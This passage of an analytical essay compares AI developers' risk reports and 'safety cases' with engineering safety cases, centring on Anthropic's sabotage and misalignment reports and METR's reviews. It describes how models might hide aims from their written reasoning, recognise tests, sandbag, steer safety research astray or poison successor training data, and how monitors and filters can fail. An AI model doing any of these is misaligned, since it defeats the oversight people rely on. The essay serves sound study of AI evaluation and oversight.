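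5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from misalignment that is present everywhere.
7. The list of threats is good enough.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

Anthropic supports the third claim with four smaller claims about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. It then rates the risk from each route to harm, lists limitations and gives an overall rating. The limitations act as defeaters. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken the evidence from those tests. The seventh claim resembles the argument the FDA asks pump manufacturers to make that their hazard analysis is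 complete.

The headings also include a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the assessment. Claude may well find mistakes in the reasoning, but it cannot count as an independent assessor of whether models like it can be trusted.

Anthropic expresses its overall risk rating in words, without a number. It raised the rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers cannot tell how large an increase this represents. If "very low" meant one in 100,000 and "low" meant one in 1,000, the risk would have risen a hundredfold. An engineer would also want to know which rating would have stopped the company from using the models.

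The same article presents another disclosure as more serious. Filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on its contractors' chats for about eleven months. The Nimrod safety case similarly relied on a fire suppression system that the bay did not have. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapse, but METR's two published reviews of the August report cover misalignment and automated research, not the chapter on weapons.

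### The pilot review

METR had from 20 August to 28 October 2025 to review the pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in public use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what its staff saw: the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. They could also question Anthropic employees and talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of Opus 4.

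Anthropic had examined nine routes by which a model's sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models. It relied on three general claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. It also agreed that each of the nine routes added little risk.

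The most useful part of the review was a checklist of the assumptions that the argument depended on, each of which METR asked Anthropic to confirm or deny. One concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing about bad behaviour there, the model may stop writing about it but keep behaving badly, which would falsely reassure people who read the reasoning. Anthropic first answered that training pressure of this kind had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

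QinetiQ could have done the same for the Nimrod if its staff had read BAE's reports. METR's questions also led Anthropic to fix some issues, which is partly why the number listed in METR's review fell from six significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version to three significant and nine minor ones in the final version.

Three issues remained. The first was that a model might hide an aim without putting it into words. The second was that Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule out that Opus 4 recognised when it was being tested. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, which existing models could be capable of if the company took no precautions. METR still accepted the conclusion, because Opus 4's abilities were limited and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

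METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but had managed to interview only one by the time it published. That person's account matched the company's. However, if one employee in five knew of something that contradicted the answers, a single interview would have an 80% chance of missing it, compared with about 11% for ten interviews.

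### The same conclusion on weaker grounds

The next review, in March 2026, covered a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, another draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic revised its report during the process, so METR reviewed both the 11 February and 3 March versions.

METR again agreed with the overall conclusion. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment tests, which is the chance that they would detect misalignment if it were there. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned before any testing, and that a well-behaved model always passes. A pass reduces that chance to about 0.5% if the tests catch nine out of ten misaligned models, but only to about 4.5% if they catch one in ten.

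Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less information when they reviewed the August 2026 report for METR, relying only on Anthropic's internal version of it. They called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

The best guess of METR's reviewers was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.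 Someone who read only the public report could therefore have been too confident.

The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with most of its argument. They relied mainly on the first of its eight claims, which is about what the models can do. Like other inability arguments, that claim will weaken as models become more capable.

METR's reviews of another danger support the same conclusion. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February argument about automated research, the possibility that AI speeds up AI development dangerously. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

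### Company laptops, and a right to redact

METR's rights varied by project in 2026. Companies could not block its industry-wide *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, though METR said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". In September, Anthropic could still edit METR's summary of the tests METR had run on Claude Opus 5.5, and METR then approved the summary. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

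Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-member METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms. Team members have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

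Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire; the last two specialise in what happens inside AI models. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime.

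METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive confidential data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, which gave it much more latitude than the redaction categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

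METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. In the 2025 pilot, by contrast, the redactions were small and METR judged them reasonable. METR saw more in 2026, but outsiders could check less of its reasoning. They have to rely more on METR's judgement, so its competence and independence matter more.

### METR and the safety assessor

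The table compares METR's role at Anthropic with that of an independent safety assessor under British military and self-driving car rules.

| | Independent safety assessor | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Often by the organisation that owns the safety case | By Anthropic |
| Payment | Usually by the organisation that needs the assessment | Unpaid for the tests of Claude Opus 5.5 |
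| Competence | Safety engineering and the technology in question | Frontier models and how to test them |
| Scope | The whole safety case | Selected catastrophic risks |
| Publication | Usually only to the customer or regulator | Public, with redactions |
| Power to stop a release | Advises someone who can refuse | Advises Anthropic and the public |

The owner of a British military safety case may choose its reviewer, so engineers cannot object merely because Anthropic chose its own. They could object if something put undue pressure on the reviewer, but money is probably not the main pressure. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement (METR 2026), and by August it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. Many engineering consultants depend more directly on money from the companies they assess.

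The objections about personal ties and access are harder to dismiss. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Losing access would hurt METR, because its best evidence comes from inside the companies. METR has still criticised Anthropic in public, and the October review shows little sign that it was afraid to give offence.

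Anthropic asks evaluators for expertise in assessing what frontier models can do, including how tests can mislead. This expertise is essential here, and few safety engineers have it, but it does not replace training in hazard analysis. METR's staff did find a gap in the pilot's list of threats. Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model might do safety research badly, and paid too little attention to whether it might steer researchers towards the wrong questions. Mylius would expect a systematic method to find more such gaps. The team that reviewed DeepMind's scheming case had both kinds of expertise but lacked METR's access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the new arrangement in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

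### A reviewer who can only publish

Anthropic compares the embedded team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking law, rejects the comparison in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. METR can only investigate and report, whereas bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. Hill thinks that evaluators whom a company selects, and whose findings it can ignore, look much like an internal compliance department. Hill concedes that examiners with these powers have still failed to prevent large bank failures, and that critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks.

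Defenders of the arrangement can point out that many industries disclose less to the public. An assessor's doubts about a military aircraft normally stay between the assessor and the ministry. The public learned how QinetiQ had handled the Nimrod safety case only because a barrister investigated 14 deaths. METR's judgment that Anthropic's evidence is inadequate is public, and journalists, legislators and rival companies can use it against Anthropic. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models, accepts in the same article that evaluators have no veto, but they can make sure a company knows about a risk before it decides.

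Independent assessment works only if the review arrives before the decision. METR's review of the misalignment argument appeared 97 days after the date that the August report covers. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, but it had ten business days of access and looked only at the model's effect on AI research. It did not try to verify whether the model complied with Anthropic's thresholds or was well aligned.

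From an engineer's point of view, an assessment is only partly independent if the assessor has no agreed criteria and a bad result has no consequences. The assessor of an oil platform's safety case does not need the power to shut the platform down, because the regulator, HSE, could refuse the case. When METR disagrees with Anthropic, the company decides what to do about it. Anthropic also sets the criteria. It changed its threshold for automated AI research after its previous risk report, then judged whether its own models had crossed the new one.

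METR's findings could have consequences even without a veto. Anthropic could publish a fixed threshold before each review and promise to act as though its models had crossed it whenever METR finds it plausible that they have. Under that promise, METR's November finding would have required Anthropic to act as though its models had crossed the early warning threshold in July, even if its own staff disagreed.

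## The dispute over what the term means and whose expertise counts

Anthropic calls its documents risk reports, so METR could judge the argument without first deciding whether it was a safety case. Other AI developers and researchers do use the engineers' term, and critics accuse them of diluting its meaning.

### What the definitions keep

Under the Ministry of Defence's definition, reproduced in the ASEMS glossary entry *Safety Case*, the argument in a safety case must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The table lists this alongside three definitions from the AI literature and two by safety researchers at York, one from Fearnley and Habli's *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the other from the abstract of the critique by Feakins and colleagues.

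| Definition | What the argument has to show | Stated use | Operating environment | Standard of acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | The system is safe | Yes | Yes | Only in the accompanying procedure |
| Clymer and colleagues, March 2024 | AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe | No | Yes, as the "deployment setting" | A probability threshold, such as 0.1% |
| Buhl and colleagues, October 2024 | The system is safe enough | Optional | Yes, in a broad sense | Yes, as stated objectives |
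| Fearnley and Habli, 2025 | The system is acceptably safe | Yes | Yes | The word "acceptably" |
| Feakins and colleagues, March 2026 | The system is acceptably safe to deploy | No | Yes, as a "given context" | The word "acceptably" |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Not specified; the argument is "about risk" | No | No | No |

The main thing the AI definitions omit is the stated use. Buhl and colleagues cite the ministry's standard as the source of their definition, but they replaced its "given application" with an "operational context" that can include any use. The difference matters even for simple equipment. The oxygen alarm's environment is the hospital ward, and its application is warning the nurses. If an engineer rewired the alarm to control the flow of oxygen, its environment would be the same, but the safety case would no longer cover it.

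Buhl and colleagues let a developer restore part of what they removed by listing uses, such as medical diagnosis, that the safety case does not cover. The developer may then have to explain how it will prevent those uses.

The York critics' own one-sentence definition also omits the application, even though they still care about it. A short definition is therefore weak evidence of what its authors would accept in practice.

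The AI researchers were more explicit than the ministry about which risks are acceptable. The ministry's definition has only the word "safe", and the requirement that risks be tolerable and ALARP comes from its procedure. Buhl and colleagues describe the three bands many industries use: risks nobody may run, risks the operator must reduce as far as reasonably practicable, and risks that need no further work. Clymer and colleagues ask for a number, but only for catastrophes. They say this definition is specific to their paper and that others might write safety cases about harmful bias. Readers who meet the term elsewhere may not know about this restriction.

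OpenAI has the loosest wording, "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". Taken literally, this would include an argument that a training run was reckless, but it is only a passing description in a blog post.

The larger loss is in the practice, because none of the six definitions, including the ministry's, mentions hazard analysis, independent assessment or a signature. The ministry sets those requirements in its procedure. There, a safety case has to provide evidence that the safety requirements came from thorough analysis and match the system as built, and that the people in key roles were competent (ASEMS lists nine such items as a minimum). An AI developer could therefore copy the definition word for word and do none of this work. Google DeepMind came close to this in its scheming case, which left the operating context vague.

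The proposals were often better than the documents that followed them. In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues wanted developers to sketch the argument while still designing the model, so that safety would not be "tagged on at the end", and to track after release whether each safeguard worked as well as they had claimed in the safety case. Feakins and colleagues later asked for much the same. AI researchers had therefore described this part of the engineers' practice from early on, and it was mostly developers who left it out.

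### Creeping outwards and downwards

Fearnley and Habli examine the word "safety". They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who in 2016 described how words for harm gradually come to cover more. For example, in the 1970s "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against less powerful children. People later applied the word to milder behaviour, such as a single or unintended act (vertical creep), and to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or abusing someone online (horizontal creep).

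Fearnley and Habli start from the dominant definition of safety in industry, under which a safe system does not cause an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health means death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. Engineers already apply this definition through standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that some safety scientists define safety differently.

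Fearnley and Habli find horizontal creep in two places. Governments and research institutes now count systemic injustice as a safety problem, including biased hiring software and damage to democracy. AI researchers and companies have added existential risk, such as the loss of control over a highly capable AI. Vertical creep has brought in anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence on chatbots, which would once have been too mild to count. They think much of this happened because AI can do things that older machines could not.

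They do not say whether the change is good or bad overall. One benefit they see is that a developer can no longer assume everyone knows which harms a safety case covers, so it must name them and explain for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. They count quarrelling within the field as a cost, and quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares the broad use of "AI safety" to asking America's workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination as well as injuries.

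The horizontal creep is less clear for existential risk than for injustice. If a terrorist used a model's advice to start a pandemic, people would die, and death is the oldest category of harm in the engineers' definition. The scale and the lack of precedent are new. Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk also includes the loss of human autonomy, which the baseline doesn't cover. But most safety cases for frontier AI have concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage. Engineers can call those cases badly argued, but the subject falls within their own definition of safety.

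Heidy Khlaaf describes a change in the opposite direction. The producers of *Computer Says Kill*, a podcast series from Computer Says Maybe, say that Khlaaf explains in one episode how the AI industry is working to "redefine and shrink" an established field. Their summary is blunter than Khlaaf's paper with West. They call the industry's safety benchmarks a sham whose results mean nothing at best and, at worst, prove that current language models are unsafe. They put "experts" in quotation marks when referring to people who work on AI safety, and accuse these people of eroding long-established practice to rush shoddy technology into armies and infrastructure.

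The two accounts are compatible, because the term can cover more harms while requiring fewer methods. A company could include both human extinction and loneliness under "safety" and then support its claims with only test scores. A head teacher who reads that a chatbot is safe may assume this covers pupils' wellbeing, when the developer tested only whether it would help with weapons. If developers stated which concept of safety they were using, as Fearnley and Habli recommend, the head teacher would know to ask for more, but the developer would still not have done a hazard analysis.

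The benchmarks can give a good reason not to release a model, such as when it gives testers a working plan for an attack, so the claim that they mean nothing goes too far. A clean result is much weaker evidence, though companies often present it as equally strong. Companies do profit from a lenient idea of safety, but the accusation about motives is incomplete because some AI researchers with no product to sell also doubt that engineering practice suits their problem.

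### An opponent who adapts

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks AI researchers should stop treating safety engineering as their main source of inspiration. He says all the risks companies hope to address with safety cases involve an adversary, either a person who misuses the model or the model itself. Ordinary safety cases were not designed to deal with adversaries. He regards security cases as experimental, and adds that safety cases are controversial even among safety engineers, as Leveson's criticism shows.

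Shlegeris also thinks that airliners and AI systems are hard to make safe for different reasons. Engineers understand an airliner's parts, but there are so many that the main problem is managing the complexity. An AI system can be fairly simple in outline, with one model and a few tools, but nobody understands the model. Shlegeris considers computer security a poor guide because it too is mostly about managing complexity. In the online discussion that followed, someone suggested that the closest comparison was with how organisations protect themselves against their own staff.

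One critic replied that AI researchers don't yet know how to stop a model from becoming an adversary, but that this is a gap in their skills that alignment research is supposed to close, not a permanent feature of the subject. Shlegeris accepted that a developer could in theory write a safety case without treating the model as hostile, and admitted having ignored that possibility. The critic also thought the comparison with aircraft was useful because it was so unflattering to AI. People who work on AI often guess that the risk of extinction is "some double digit chance", which is far higher than the risk anyone would accept from an aeroplane.

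Another participant defended safety cases without relying on the comparison, arguing that AI companies compete to release models quickly and would have a reason to invest in safety research if they had to show that the risk was acceptable. This is a good argument, but a further reply pointed out that anyone who makes it should stop citing standard practice in other industries, because industries that face adversaries do not generally work this way. A company that cites the nuclear industry's record therefore has to answer this objection as well as the one from Feakins and colleagues.

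Buhl and colleagues have more practical reasons for departing from engineering practice. Frontier models are opaque and have open-ended uses, which makes many established risk assessment techniques hard to apply. The technology also changes too quickly for detailed rules, and developers know more about it than regulators do. They therefore prefer a flexible form of safety case in which the developer chooses the methods. They concede that a reviewer who relies on subjective judgement can more easily favour a company. In the discussion with Shlegeris, one participant feared that politicians would press a regulator to approve a weak safety case in the national interest.

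Shlegeris is right that an adversary makes ordinary failure rates unreliable. But safeguards against adversaries often fail for ordinary reasons. Anthropic left filters off its contractors' chats, so nobody had to get past them, and OpenAI's kill switch failed when the company needed it.

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to misuse a model when the filter is on, but a configuration mistake leaves it off 5% of the time. For attempts made at random times, the success rate is 5% + (95% × 1%), or 5.95%. About five out of six successes happen because the filter is off. If the company spent a year halving the share of attacks the filter misses, the success rate would fall only to about 5.5%. Correcting the configuration mistake instead would lower it to 1%. The mistake would matter even more if an attacker kept trying until the filter was off.

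Engineers are good at finding mistakes like that one, and they could do it without understanding the model. They would need help from AI researchers to judge the 99% figure, because attackers will look for whatever the filter misses. Developers who face attackers therefore need more kinds of expertise, and they still need to do the hazard analysis.

### What would count as unsafe?

When GPT-4 was new, David Manheim, who has done research on resilience, made a different complaint, that language models had no specification to be tested against. A manufacturer rates a metal rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range, so engineers can test whether it meets that specification, and they know that it has failed if it bends too far. Testers tried known ways of making a language model misbehave, but nobody had specified what the model must never do or where people must not use it. Manheim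 concluded that checking a model's safety without a standard was "meaningless", and that a model released without a stated use and proof that it met a relevant standard was unsafe.

Several readers thought this confused the facts with what people know about them. A rod is equally strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it, and a grizzly bear is dangerous even though no standards body has defined a safe bear. Manheim accepted the distinction and made a narrower claim, that people cannot claim a system is safe in some respect unless they can say what it would mean for it to be unsafe in that respect. Someone who calls a bear dangerous passes this test because they know what the bear might do.

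Others objected that tests can be informative without a specification. If skilled testers try hard to get dangerous behaviour out of a model and fail, that is some evidence that such behaviour is hard to produce. Manheim's complaint was about people who call a model safe because nobody has yet convinced them that it will hurt anyone, not about such tests. Testers who recognise dangerous behaviour already have a rough idea of what unsafe means, and Manheim thought even a vague idea would be better than what most companies had.

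One commenter dismissed standards as impossible for AI and unnecessary, since accidents happen in industries that have them. Manheim replied that this shows only that standards are not enough. A harder objection to answer was that a builder mainly has to make sure a house stays up, whereas a model that can discuss anything could cause almost any kind of harm, so a full specification would be endless. Manheim pointed out that building safety also covers radon, air quality and fire exits, which people added to the list as they learned about them. Developers could build up a specification for AI in the same way, without waiting for a complete one.

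The narrower claim is persuasive, and it requires less of AI companies than the original. When Anthropic defines a catastrophe, it says what "unsafe" would mean for that one kind of harm. Google DeepMind did not define the "severe harm" in its scheming case. The claim also limits inability arguments. A developer may be able to show that a model cannot help with a cyberattack, but the same tests would not justify calling the model safe for a pharmacist to use.

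### The word, the methods and the judges

Much of this dispute mixes three questions: whether developers misuse the term, whether their methods are good enough, and who is competent to judge. People who agree on one can disagree on the others.

BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence used "safety case" correctly for the Nimrod, but the hazard analysis was very poor. Anthropic avoids the term, and METR still found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate. A company that labelled a page of test scores a "safety case" would be misusing the term, but if the model were too weak to hurt anyone, the decision to release it might still be sound.

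Each side can also be competent on one question and not on another. Shlegeris could be right that engineering methods do not deal with a scheming model, but that would not make AI researchers good judges of a company's emergency procedures. Khlaaf could be right about the vocabulary while safety engineers misjudge what models will soon be able to do, as Bloomfield and Rushby seem to have done in 2025.

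Safety engineers and AI researchers both have something to gain from how this dispute is settled. Fearnley and Habli observe that the boundaries of a discipline affect who gets funding, whose methods carry authority and who takes part in policy debates. This doesn't make either side insincere, but it is a reason to be wary when either profession concludes that the field needs its expertise.

So far, AI researchers have had a strong position in international discussions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is a research agenda that builds on a report backed by 33 governments. Its stated aim is to encourage conversations between "AI scientists and AI policymakers", with no mention of safety engineers. The agenda does cover building trustworthy systems as well as testing and monitoring them, so it shares the York critics' view that safety work begins before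 a model is finished. Contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include staff of the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes for AI safety and security. Any of those governments could ask its institute to recruit more engineers.

The ministry's procedure offers a way to avoid deciding which profession is in charge of safety. It calls for evidence that the people in each key role were competent for it. For a frontier model, one role might be to judge whether the model is deliberately underperforming in tests, which requires an AI researcher. Another might be to look for gaps in the hazard analysis, which requires a safety engineer. Neither has special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

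### Would another name help?

If the term misleads people, developers could use a different one, such as Anthropic's "risk report", which does not imply that the system is safe. An official who receives a risk report will expect to read about dangers, so the misunderstanding that Khlaaf and West feared is less likely.

But the unfamiliar name "risk report" also lowers expectations. Because "safety case" has an established meaning, critics could point to what was missing from Google DeepMind's document. There is no comparable standard for a risk report, so a company could leave out the hazard analysis without breaking any convention. If every developer adopted the new name, engineers would lose one of their best ways to demand such analysis.

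"Assurance argument" would be a more accurate name than "safety case" for many existing documents. It resembles "assurance case", which engineers already know, and "argument" suggests that the document may be only one part of a larger case. Google DeepMind could have published an assurance argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of harmful scheming in internal use. The name would work best with the claim and setting attached, because "assurance" alone sounds at least as comforting as "safety" to non-engineers.

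There is little evidence that a new name changes how people behave. The ministry kept the old name after the Nimrod inquiry, so nobody can say whether "risk cases" would have been better. A developer under pressure to release a model could write a careless document whatever it was called.

The ministry's practice suggests keeping the name and stating openly how complete the document is. For large and complex systems, its staff use the ASEMS Safety Case Maturity Tool to compare a safety case report with an "ideal" one and identify the gaps. A project may go ahead with "caveats" when some safety information is missing. The person with authority over the project then has to consider how to tell everyone who needs to know, how to enforce any limits on use, and whether those limits create new hazards. Under the procedure, this should not be rushed to meet a deadline.

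An AI company could adopt both practices now. OpenAI, for example, could mark a safety case for a training run as lacking systematic hazard analysis and outside review, and name the person who decided to continue anyway. Readers would learn more from that than from a change of title. Caveats about use would be harder to adopt. A developer that wrote "not for medical decisions" on the safety case for a public chatbot would have to explain how it would enforce that limit on millions of users it does not know.
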